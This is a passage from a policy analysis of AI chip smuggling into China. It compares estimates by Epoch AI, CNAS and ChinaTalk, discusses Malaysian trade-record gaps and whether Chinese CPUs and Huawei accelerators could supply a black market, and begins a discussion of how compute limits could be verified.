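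Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said the known schemes set a minimum for the total, and that it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the trade remains hidden (interviewed in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner 2026). Epoch is more careful, and treats the sum of the allegations as neither a minimum nor a maximum. That seems right, because almost 40% of the sum involves one company that denies wrongdoing and faces no charges.

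### Chips on sale in China

For its other estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In July 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that more than 70 distributors were advertising restricted chips, and its reporters contacted 25 of them. Epoch assumes there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024. Its range for 2025 is wider, between 20 and 200, because fewer journalists counted sellers that year. Epoch assumes that most sell between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

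If 75 sellers each moved 1,600 chips a year, they would move 120,000 in total. Epoch estimates that about 18% of smuggled chips bypass these sellers because the final user arranges the import, which would raise the total to 146,000. The sellers would move about 8,000 chips a year at the bottom of the 2024 ranges for both the number of sellers and the chips per seller, and 1.8 million at the top.

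Epoch assumed that sellers' volumes partly rise and fall together with the market but also vary individually. Treating the volumes as fully independent would make the total look much more certain than it is, because good and bad years would mostly cancel out. The range would be too wide to be useful if all sellers were assumed to always sell the same amount. Epoch allowed for much larger sellers between April and July 2025, when the US government was blocking H20 sales to China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in over $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one trader handled almost $400 million.

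This method gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch then averaged the two sets of simulated totals, giving more weight to the missing chips because the court cases contain specific quantities. The resulting median is 660,000, closer to 700,000 than to 530,000 despite the weighting, because both sets include a few very high totals, and averaging one of these with an ordinary total still gives a high number.

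Averaging also narrows the range, perhaps too much. The combined lower bound of 290,000 is higher than the lower bound of either method alone. That is reasonable if the two methods' errors are unrelated and partly cancel out. But several cases appear in both estimates, and the same few newspapers supplied much of the information about missing chips and about sellers. If those reports exaggerated the trade, both estimates would be too high, and averaging them would not correct the error.

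### The estimates by CNAS and ChinaTalk

In a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Grunewald and Fist estimate that between about 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. In October 2023, they had forecast a median of only 12,500 for the following year. Their paper also provided the model for Epoch's count of sellers.

Grunewald and Fist consider two kinds of smuggling. In one, small traders buy chips through shell companies. In the other, a real cloud company in South or Southeast Asia orders between 10,000 and 100,000 chips and sends 40% to 99% of them on to China. They put the chance that small traders were an important route in 2024 at 95%, but the chance that cloud companies were smuggling alongside them at only 20%. If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, it is an example of the second kind. Even if all 50,000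 missing chips went to China, Megaspeed would have passed on 37% of its imports, slightly below the 40% minimum that Grunewald and Fist assumed.

Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese websites and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for individual cards. Sellers who disclosed their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips in servers or 400 as cards. If the other sellers had as many, the listings would represent nearly 100,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable, since some listings may be fake and one trader can run several shops, but the biggest deals probably never appear online. They also admit that they focused on how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail, which would tend to make their estimate too high.

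ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that 452,000 H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, combining the CNAS figure for 2024 with a new simulation for 2025. The Supermicro indictment alone raised the 2025 estimate by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

| Estimate (H100e) | 2024 | 2025 | Total | 90% range of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, converted by Epoch | 103,000 | – | – | – |
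| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as a full H100. Epoch's conversion of the CNAS figure is lower because it includes many older A100s, each worth about a third of an H100. With Epoch's conversion, ChinaTalk's total would fall to about 415,000. Epoch's figure for 2025 is higher mainly because it assumes about half of the smuggled chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwells.

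The three estimates are similar, but they share assumptions and sources, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. ChinaTalk used the CNAS result directly, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's ranges for sellers and volumes. All three relied on the same small set of press reports, and the two later ones used the same indictment. Later statistics may not provide an independent check either, because Epoch's data on who owns the world's AI chips has included its own smuggling estimate since 30 April 2026.

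### The gap in Malaysia's trade records

Customs records are a more independent source. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China.

Smuggling could easily produce such a gap. Someone sending restricted servers out of Malaysia has a reason to misdeclare them, but an importer in China can declare them openly and pay the duty. In October 2026, Malaysian customs officers stopped 30 servers with advanced AI chips, worth $12.2 million, that the exporter had declared as electric components (Associated Press, *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls*, 2026). Malaysia has required permits for such exports since 2025.

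If the whole $3.2 billion difference were smuggled AI servers, at the same price per unit of computing power as Supermicro's, it would amount to about 180,000 H100e. That is over a quarter of Epoch's central estimate, and all of it would have gone through one country. But we cannot add this figure to the servers in the court cases, because both may include some of the same servers.

There are innocent explanations too. Customs offices usually record imports by the country that made the goods, but exports by the place they are going next. A server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore would count as Malaysian in China's figures and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. Malaysia does make servers in large numbers. TrendForce (2025) reported that Supermicro's new plant in Johor could produce up to 5,000 racks a month. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may not appear in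 Malaysia's export figures.

Officials in the two countries may also classify the same machine differently, one as a computer and the other as computer parts. Tom's Hardware points out that customs codes do not separate AI servers from cheap laptops. China's import values normally include freight and insurance, but those costs could not explain a sixfold difference in a shipment's value.

Epoch says only that the data are consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, which is fair. The evidence for smuggling would be stronger if the gap had opened when the US tightened its export controls and if there were no similar gap for products that nobody smuggles.

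Seizures are small by comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that officials have linked one network to at least five cases, together worth a little over $25 million. That is less than 1% of the gap. However, the two largest seizures date from 2026, after the period the trade data covers, and officials have not said where the servers were going.

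### Smuggling in 2026

None of the three estimates covers 2026, and the evidence for that year is mixed. Prices rose after the crackdown early in the year, which suggests that supply fell, but Malaysian officers were still finding servers in June and October. Beijing's resistance to the H200 also limited the legal alternatives to smuggled chips.

The number of smuggled chips could have fallen in 2026 while their total computing power rose. A Blackwell B200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. Smuggling 200,000 B200s in 2026 would therefore have supplied as much computing power as 500,000 H100s, slightly more than Epoch's median estimate for the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025.

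New evidence about 2025 is still appearing. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, confirmed on 30 November 2026 that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that financing documents connect the rack to a site associated with Alice Huang, formerly of Megaspeed. This makes it more plausible that some of Megaspeed's missing chips also reached China, but Gigabyte has not named its customer, and one rack is weak evidence about the other 50,000 chips.

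### China's other sources of computing power

ChinaTalk also estimated how much computing power Chinese companies get in other ways:

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
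| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Smuggled chips make up about a sixth of this total, or a quarter if rented chips are left out. Epoch's estimate of a third also leaves out rented chips.

Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, got the same total of 2.8 million by working backward from how much computing power China's AI models need. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on an assumption about how much the chips are used. Corvino calculated that China needs at least 558,000 H100e, then assumed that the country's chips are in use only 20% of the time on average. At 40%, the total would have been 1.4 million.

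Counting in H100e undervalues the legal purchases. These include about 1.5 million H20s, which are good at running finished models but count as only 224,000 H100e. Smuggled chips are more valuable for training. Grunewald and Fist estimated that smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the training capacity China acquired in 2024, but only 6% of its capacity to run models.

Rented chips are the most uncertain source. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is everything left on the world's rental market after subtracting chips used by American AI labs and other companies that do not rent them out. King thinks the lower figure, which comes from press reports, is probably closer to the truth.

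Some of the deals are large. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 45 times as many chips as can now serve Chinese companies at one site without an American licence. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant chips for large training runs, because signals take too long to travel. But the delay matters between chips that work together, and those can all be in the same building abroad.

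### What the leakage says about export controls

The controls have let a lot of computing power through to China. If Epoch's central estimate is right, smuggling supplied more than half as much as legal imports and domestic production combined. In ChinaTalk's figures, 52% of China's computing power came from smuggled chips, which the controls failed to stop, and rented chips, which they did not clearly cover.

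Yet most of the world's AI chips have stayed out of China. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China made itself. Smuggled chips were about 3% of the world total in Epoch's central estimate and about 7% at the top of its range. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* concludes that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to come close to the big American cloud companies. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months, so smugglers would have to expand just as quickly to keep their share.

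These percentages do not measure what the controls achieved, because China would have had fewer chips than the United States anyway. Measuring that would require knowing how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Nobody knows, but it was probably a lot more than they got. Among 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, Grunewald and Fist found only two trained on Chinese chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder said that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips, which suggests that it could not get all the chips it wanted from smugglers.

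Smuggled chips are also harder to use well because many come in small lots from different traders and, as ChinaTalk notes, nobody knows how well engineers outside Nvidia can repair them. The controls seem to have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China without cutting off the supply.

That may be good enough to keep the United States ahead, but not to enforce a joint cap. One per cent of Epoch's central estimate is 6,600 H100e, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on a training run in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about two days. Even if Beijing helped stop the smuggling, inspectors would not know how many smuggled chips were already in China. If Chinese officials declared 290,000 smuggled H100e, they could be declaring all of them or less than a fifth.

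## Whether Chinese processors could supply a black market

Smuggled Chinese processors would have to compete with the American ones already in a country that restricted AI hardware. Chinese manufacturers would need surplus stock, and the Chinese government would have to allow it to leave China. Russia is the closest precedent, although foreign sanctions, rather than a domestic ban, have cut its buyers off from American processors.

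### The CPU makers

China has six main families of CPU. They differ most in their instruction set, the list of basic commands a processor understands. A program built for one instruction set does not run directly on another.

| Maker | Instruction set | Ordinary Windows programs | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loongson | LoongArch, its own | Only through translation software | Government computers and servers |
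| Hygon | x86, under a licence from AMD | Yes | Servers |
| Zhaoxin | x86, through the Taiwanese company VIA | Yes | Office computers |
| Phytium | Arm | Arm versions, or through translation | Government computers and servers |
| Huawei (Kunpeng) | Arm | Arm versions, or through translation | Huawei's servers and cloud |
| Sunway | Its own | No | Supercomputers |

Someone replacing an Intel or AMD machine would have the least trouble switching to Hygon or Zhaoxin. Hygon says its latest server chip has 128 cores and does 15% more work per clock cycle than its predecessor (Mujtaba, 2026, *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon*).

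In independent tests by the website Phoronix, Loongson's 12-core desktop chip, the 3B6000 of 2025, scored an average of 249, against 775 for AMD's Ryzen 5 9600X, a mid-range chip from 2024 with half as many cores. CNews' *Чуда не случилось. Новейший китайский суверенный процессор разгромно проиграл AMD Ryzen* (2026) adds that the fastest AMD chips scored about five times as much as the 3B6000, which beat only a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer. Comptoir Hardware's *Loongson 3B6000, le processeur chinois face aux Ryzen et Core* (2026) notes that the 3B6000 did match the Ryzen 5 in one rendering test.

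Loongson expects its next desktop chip, due in 2027, to come close to Intel's processors of late 2021, according to Telepolis.pl's *Chiny szykują nowy sprzęt. Nie wiadomo, czy się śmiać, czy płakać*. It will use an old 12-nanometre process, which Chinese factories can run without the most advanced lithography machines. *China’s Loongson launches homegrown 16-core server CPU built on LoongArch architecture* (Uko, 2026) describes an even more modest server chip, which uses 40 watts and is meant for small companies' file and web servers.

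### Loongson in Russia

In December 2022 the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Beijing had banned exports of Loongson's chips because the Chinese military used them. Feng's *China bans export of Loongson chips due to strategic importance* and Tom's Hardware's *China Bans Exports of Loongson CPUs to Russia, Other Countries* both note that the report relied on unnamed sources. Russia's arms industry had been testing the processors as replacements for Intel's and AMD's, according to RFE/RL.

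If the ban existed, it did not hold for long. CNews reports that devices with Loongson chips appeared in Russia within a year. In March 2026 a Russian company called Tramplin Electronics, then 11 months old, showed samples of its "Irtysh" processors with 16 and 32 cores. Their specifications exactly match those of Loongson's 3C6000 server chips. Tom's Hardware's *11-month old Russian outfit claims it has developed 16-core and 32-core chips* concludes that they are most likely Loongson chips with Cyrillic lettering, since nobody could design such a processor from scratch in under a year.

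The business has since become more open. In July Tramplin completed the paperwork to sell Loongson servers throughout the Eurasian Economic Union, Russia's customs bloc, according to CNews' *Разработчик процессора «Иртыш» получил разрешение на продажу китайских серверов Loongson в России* (2026). By September Tramplin was delivering its first production batches of Irtysh chips, according to a ComNews interview with Tramplin's chief executive (2026). MIET's *Russia to launch packaging of Irtysh processors* describes an agreement to move packaging, the final stage of manufacturing, to Russia.

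People outside China can therefore buy a Chinese server CPU, and sanctions can create a market for one even if it is far from the best. When a YouTube channel paired the 32-core Irtysh with a recent AMD graphics card, The Witcher 3 ran at only 30 frames a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian-Chinese Irtysh 32-core CPU runs The Witcher 3 at 30 FPS*. But selling the chip is legal in Russia. It would count as smuggling only under Chinese law, and only if the reported ban is real and covers this model.

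About 84% of the AI accelerator cards sold in Russia in 2025 were Nvidia's, even though buyers could not get them officially and their government is on good terms with Beijing. The most popular was the RTX 4060, a gaming card. Tom's Hardware's *While the U.S. flip-flops on chip sanctions* says Nvidia's cards reach Russia at a premium through grey channels in China, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and India. Allen Maggard, an analyst at C4ADS, expects Russia to move towards Chinese chips because its civilian companies cannot afford Western ones in large numbers.

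### How CPUs came under the chip controls

Some American CPUs already count as restricted AI hardware, apparently by accident. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined more than 900 AI chips after the 2023 rule. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had not named CPUs among the products it meant to control, but its thresholds apply to any chip that reaches them. Designers had begun to build matrix units into CPU cores. These units multiply whole grids of numbers at once, as accelerators do, without passing data back and forth to a separate chip.

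CSET found that three Tachyum CPUs and Tesla's D1 chip might need a full licence for export to China, and that 13 of Intel's Xeon server CPUs might need an expedited one. CSET calculates a CPU's TPP by multiplying the operations each core performs per clock cycle by the number of cores, the clock speed and the bit length. A 64-core Xeon that runs at 2.9 billion cycles a second, with 2,048 8-bit operations per core per cycle, performs 380 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 380 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of about 3,000, a fifth of the H100's.

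CSET expected American companies to switch off the matrix units in chips for China, as Intel had once disabled a similar feature in its desktop processors. It also warned that Chinese customers might move to domestic CPUs early, for fear of losing access to American ones. Intel earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2023. But exempting CPUs would let Chinese companies run models on them and keep their scarce accelerators for training.

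By the same method, the 32-core Loongson has a TPP of only about 100, if its published peak of 1.6 trillion operations a second refers to 64-bit numbers, as it seems to. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover many ordinary computers. Buyers would need a smuggler to get a Loongson only if the government had restricted home and office computers, or banned Chinese chips for some other reason.

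One Chinese CPU, the LX2, is far above the American threshold. It has 304 Arm cores with matrix units and powers LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen that became the world's fastest in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The LX2 performs 960 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 7,680, almost half the H100's. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) notes that the chip's manufacturer and production process are undisclosed, though one industry analyst attributes it to Huawei. There is no sign that anyone sells the LX2 on the open market.

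### Running a model on a CPU

To produce each token (a word or part of one), a computer has to read the model's active parameters from memory. If it serves one user at a time, its speed therefore has a simple upper limit:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

The 32-core Loongson, or Irtysh C632, has eight memory channels. Each transfers 8 bytes at a time, 3.2 billion times a second, so together they carry about 205 gigabytes a second. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, and the processor must read all of them to produce each token. It can therefore produce at most 205 ÷ 16, or about 13, tokens a second. That is roughly ten words a second, more than twice as fast as most people read. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would raise the limit to 51 tokens a second but somewhat reduce the quality of the output.

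The table gives the limits for that model and for one with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each.

| Chip | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 16 GB model (tokens/s) | 70 GB model (tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loongson, 32 cores | 205 | 13 | 3 |
| LX2, from its HBM | 4,000 | 250 | Does not fit |
| LX2, from its ordinary memory | 240 | 15 | 3 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1,600 | 100 | 23 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 4,000 | 250 | 57 |
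| Nvidia B300 | 8,000 | 500 | 114 |

The two rows for the LX2 show how much its speed depends on memory. The processor has only 32 gigabytes of HBM. Its ordinary memory is much larger, but *High-Order Spectral Element Methods for Wave Propagation on ARM Multicore CPU* (2026) gives a bandwidth of just 120 gigabytes a second for each half of the processor. When a model is too big for the HBM, the LX2 is hardly faster than the Loongson.

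Ordinary memory is cheap, though, and some very large models need only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V4 has up to a trillion parameters but uses around 37 billion at a time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model would need about 500 gigabytes of memory, and each token would require reading 18.5 gigabytes. A Loongson server with enough memory could run one of China's best models at up to 11 tokens a second.

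Reading a long prompt would be much slower, because the processor can handle many tokens at once and arithmetic speed becomes the limit. Each active parameter needs about two operations per token, so a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes 7.4 × 10¹⁴ operations. The Loongson would need nearly eight minutes at the peak rate its maker gives, while an H100 at its peak rate would need less than half a second. Someone asking a private question could tolerate the delay, but it would severely slow an AI agent that has to reread long documents and computer code all day.

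### Training on CPUs

Training is far less practical. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 of the 32-core Loongsons would perform about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take almost four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit on training runs in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A single server with eight H100s, also running at half speed, would take about as long. At $25,000 per H100, the Loongsons would have to cost less than $20 each to be worth buying instead, even before counting electricity and cables.

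The comparison somewhat understates the Loongson's speed at AI training, which can use shorter numbers than the 64-bit ones its rating seems to assume. If shorter numbers made it four times as fast, the run would take about a year, and 10,000 smuggled processors would replace 33 H100s.

The LX2 makes training on CPUs realistic, but only for a state. According to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer*, 40,960 LX2s sustained 1.54 × 10¹⁸ operations a second while training a model for compressing satellite data. That is about 38 trillion operations a second per chip, or 16% of peak. At that rate, 10,000 LX2s would perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and all 40,960 would take seven and a half days. About 380 H100s running at half their peak speed could match the 10,000 LX2s and would fit into a few dozen racks. Each LX2 also draws 690 watts, about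 as much as an H100.

LineShine's designers built matrix units into the CPU so they would not need GPUs, according to Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*. The machine leads the world in the high-precision arithmetic that scientific simulations need, but came fourth in a test that allows lower precision. Experts quoted in Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) said the result may show more about Beijing's wish to be self-sufficient than about its place in the AI race.

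A black market in Chinese CPUs could therefore serve people who want to run a downloaded model privately and do not mind waiting. They could use it to translate, draft text and process documents overnight, or for some harmful purposes, such as writing fraudulent messages. The market could not supply a company with millions of customers or anyone training a large model. Old Intel and AMD machines can do the same private jobs, usually faster, and hundreds of millions of them are in use. Smuggled Chinese CPUs would find many buyers only if a government confiscated those machines or they wore out.

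If the compute needed to run dangerous AI fell, slow processors would eventually become more dangerous, but so would every old Intel computer. Unlike Brazil's smugglers, a dealer in Loongson processors would usually be selling something worse than what customers already had at home.

### Huawei's accelerators and Chinese graphics cards

Huawei's Ascend accelerators would be far more useful contraband. The 2026 model comes in two versions. The 950PR, designed mainly for reading prompts, uses cheaper and slower memory. The 950DT has 144 gigabytes of fast memory for work that needs more bandwidth. Both perform about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, half as many as the H100. The Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes both Huawei chips without the extreme ultraviolet machines that ASML is barred from selling to China.

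Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Those 1.5 million are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, which is equivalent to 23 million. Memory is the main obstacle. Half of the Ascends are 950PRs, which don't use HBM, and another 430,000 are older 910Cs, for which Huawei is using up foreign HBM that it stockpiled or smuggled in. The remaining 320,000 or so are 950DTs. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

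The shortage has raised prices. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs around $20,000, but Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* puts the price at about $37,000. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reports a recent price increase of 60%, which would account for most of the difference. Tom's Hardware also reports that Huawei has told customers to find their own HBM for its next model.

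Nvidia's B300 costs roughly $40,000 on the legal market. It performs 6.75 times as many 4-bit operations a second as the 950DT and has twice the memory bandwidth. So where both chips are contraband, a buyer who mainly needs bandwidth should choose the 950DT only if it costs less than half as much as a B300. For work limited by arithmetic speed, it would have to cost less than 15% as much. At legal prices, the 950DT is too expensive in both cases. It would be cheap enough in both if a B300 cost $375,000, the per-chip price based on the Shenzhen trader's unverified price for a B300 server.

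Black-market buyers could want Chinese accelerators in a place where American ones were extremely scarce. American accelerators would probably not be that scarce in the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing capacity. Under a new domestic restriction, employees or owners could divert chips already in the country.

A buyer who got only a few dozen Ascends from a smuggler would also lose one of Huawei's main advantages, which is that it makes up for weak chips by linking many of them. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 across 16 racks. The buyer would also have to use Huawei's CANN software, which is less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, though DeepSeek has made this easier by adapting V4 to it.

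Chinese graphics cards are cheaper and easier to carry. The Shanghai start-up Lisuan sells its 6-nanometre LX 7G100 for about $480. Lisuan had suggested the card would rival Nvidia's RTX 4060, but independent tests in China placed it closer to the RTX 3060, released in 2021. Loongson's first graphics card is due in 2027 and should match a budget AMD card from 2017. If a government banned new gaming cards, some people might well buy a Lisuan, but Lisuan's cards would compete with millions of used Nvidia cards that are about as fast and run far more AI software.

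### The Intel block of 2015

In early 2015 the US government put four Chinese supercomputing institutions on the Entity List because it believed their machines were helping to develop nuclear weapons. It then refused to let Intel supply the processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2 in Guangzhou, then the fastest computer in the world.

In June 2016 another Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, took first place with processors designed in China. It had 40,960 chips with 260 cores each and could perform 93 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the standard test. People often cite the story as a warning that export controls backfire.

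The US block probably strengthened support for Chinese chips, but it did not create them. TaihuLight appeared little more than a year after the block, which is too short a time to design a processor and build a supercomputer around it, and an earlier Sunway machine had already used Chinese chips in 2011. Engineers did respond to the block by upgrading Tianhe-2 with a Chinese accelerator, but they finished about three years after it.

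TaihuLight was also weak at work that depends on memory. Dongarra reports that it reached 0.3% of its theoretical speed in a test of irregular calculations that resemble many scientific problems. After it lost the lead, no Chinese machine topped the TOP500 list again until LineShine, which was still first in November 2026 (TOP500, 2026). China could concentrate its best chips in one national laboratory long before it could make enough good ones for ordinary customers, let alone foreign smugglers.

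### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that a shortage of chips gives Chinese companies a reason to invest and a guaranteed market. It adds that Huawei already sells phones and network equipment across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and that these customers might build their data centres with Huawei too if its chips became nearly as good as American ones. It concludes that the United States should sell China capable chips, but not the best ones.

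Market shares seem to support this. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from almost 95% to 50% in four years, and he has since said it is zero. Huawei's sales rose sharply over the same period. The company expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware.

Those shares come from an executive who wants the controls lifted, and the zero leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also covers only new sales, not the chips Chinese companies already have. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese manufacturers supplied only about half of the computing capacity inside China. The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek and other leading developers still train their models mostly on Nvidia's chips and use Chinese chips more for running them.

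The opposing view is that Beijing would have pursued self-sufficiency anyway. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares chips to generators, whose manufacturer cannot control what a customer powers with one or stop the customer from replacing it. Anthropic and Google moved much of their work away from Nvidia without any government telling them to. Mishel Kondi of C4ADS points out that China announced its Made in China 2025 industrial plan in 2015, seven years before the main chip controls. Work on Loongson's processors began in 2001.

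Beijing's refusal of the H200 is the best evidence for this second view. If scarcity had been the only motive, Chinese officials would have welcomed the chips when Washington offered them. But wanting a domestic industry was not enough to build one. The industry most lacked customers, and the controls probably supplied them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had little reason to put up with the immature software of Chinese chips while they could buy Nvidia's.

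The controls have also limited supply. They keep Huawei from buying the best lithography machines and, legally, the best memory, so it has more orders than it can fill. A black market abroad would depend more on how many processors Chinese manufacturers can make than on their motive to make them. So far, American policy has given them a large market at home but kept them from making enough processors to supply it.

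### Huawei's customers abroad

Washington has tried to keep Ascends out of other countries as well. In 2025 the Trump administration warned that using the Ascend 910C could violate American export rules. The legal argument is that Huawei probably obtained the chip by breaking those rules, which forbid people to use or trade goods when they know of such a violation. Epoch AI notes that investigators who took a 910C apart found processor silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. The argument is harder to make for newer Ascends with more Chinese parts, although SMIC's factories contain American equipment.

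An American company that bought 910Cs would already be taking a legal risk, even though no law limits how much computing power it may own. By contrast, nothing in Loongson's Entity List designation forbids anyone to buy its CPUs. The United States added Loongson to the list in 2023, as TechSpot reported, to stop others from supplying it with American technology.

Despite the warning, Malaysia is leaning towards Huawei's 910C for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit ($494 million), according to The Business Times' *Malaysia eyes Huawei chips for AI project despite US warning*. It would be the first government known to have officially chosen Chinese accelerators over American ones. Huawei is also bidding for a data centre in Egypt. The head of its Latin American cloud business has said it is considering deploying Ascend chips in that region too, Patrick (2026) reported in *Huawei considering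 deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*.

These would be public contracts, and small ones for Huawei. If Malaysia spent its whole budget on chips at $20,000 each, it would get about 25,000, less than 2% of Huawei's output for 2026. But smugglers could later move chips from Malaysia, where they would be legal, to buyers in countries where they were illegal.

### Would China have chips to spare?

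Few Chinese processors could reach a black market for now. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said in September that the company could not meet demand even in China and so had no plan for a full international launch. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* adds that Huawei supplies limited volumes to a few countries where demand is especially strong. DeepSeek alone wants at least 160,000 950DT processors for one data centre, half of all that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

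Russia's largest bank, Sberbank, wants Chinese processors for its GigaChat model. According to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, it would have to wait behind Chinese companies including ByteDance, which has ordered $5.6 billion of 950PRs. If a state-backed bank in a friendly country has trouble getting processors, a smuggler would presumably have to outbid Chinese companies to get any.

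A shortage is stronger evidence against a mass market than against a dangerous leak. One per cent of Huawei's output in 2026 would be 15,000 chips, or 8,800 H100e. On paper, these chips could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half at half their peak speed. Huawei's less mature software would probably make this take longer, but still only days. Thefts and false orders on that scale could go unnoticed in a market where thousands of companies are competing for hardware.

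Supply should also loosen over time. Huawei plans to release a chip twice as fast in 2027 and another upgrade in 2028, and Chinese memory makers are expanding. Data centres that upgrade will have old 910Cs and 950s to sell. If a black market in Chinese accelerators develops, second-hand chips are a more likely source than new ones, because domestic customers would no longer be competing so hard for the older models.

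Whether Beijing would stop the trade depends on who imposed the restriction. Under a joint limit, Chinese police would have a duty to prevent it. If the United States restricted only its own residents, China would gain little by enforcing an American law, and The Straits Times describes a Beijing-backed campaign to get Chinese AI technology adopted abroad. Chinese officials would still want to keep scarce accelerators in the country, at least for the next few years, but they might be much less concerned about CPUs. A company sells the Irtysh in Russia under its own name and gives interviews about it, which suggests that Beijing either dropped the reported Loongson ban or never meant it to be strict.

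Most people who wanted to evade a domestic limit would not need a Chinese processor. They could use a Chinese model through a website or rent Chinese computing power over the internet. China's draft export controls would still allow access through websites and apps. Smuggled hardware would appeal mainly to people who could not let anyone else see what they were doing, or whose government had also blocked the foreign services.

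## Whether chips can be located and hidden sites found

A joint limit on chips and a campaign against smuggling both depend on knowing where the chips are. Inspectors could probably monitor declared chips and track new ones from the factory to a data centre. Finding a hidden cluster would be much harder, especially one with fewer than about 10,000 H100e. New ways of checking a chip's location could help catch smugglers, but Beijing suspects that they are back doors, which give outsiders hidden access to a system.

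### The three tasks

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that someone must control every group of chips large enough to break an agreement. Enforcers therefore have to keep monitored chips compliant, stop new chips from leaking and find hidden capacity.

Monitored chips are the easiest to deal with because inspectors know where they are. Inspectors can use the cameras and power measurements proposed in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, rerun a declared job to check the result and, if they still have doubts, cut the power to the whole building. A lower limit on computing power would mean more buildings to monitor, but each chip would be as easy to check as before.

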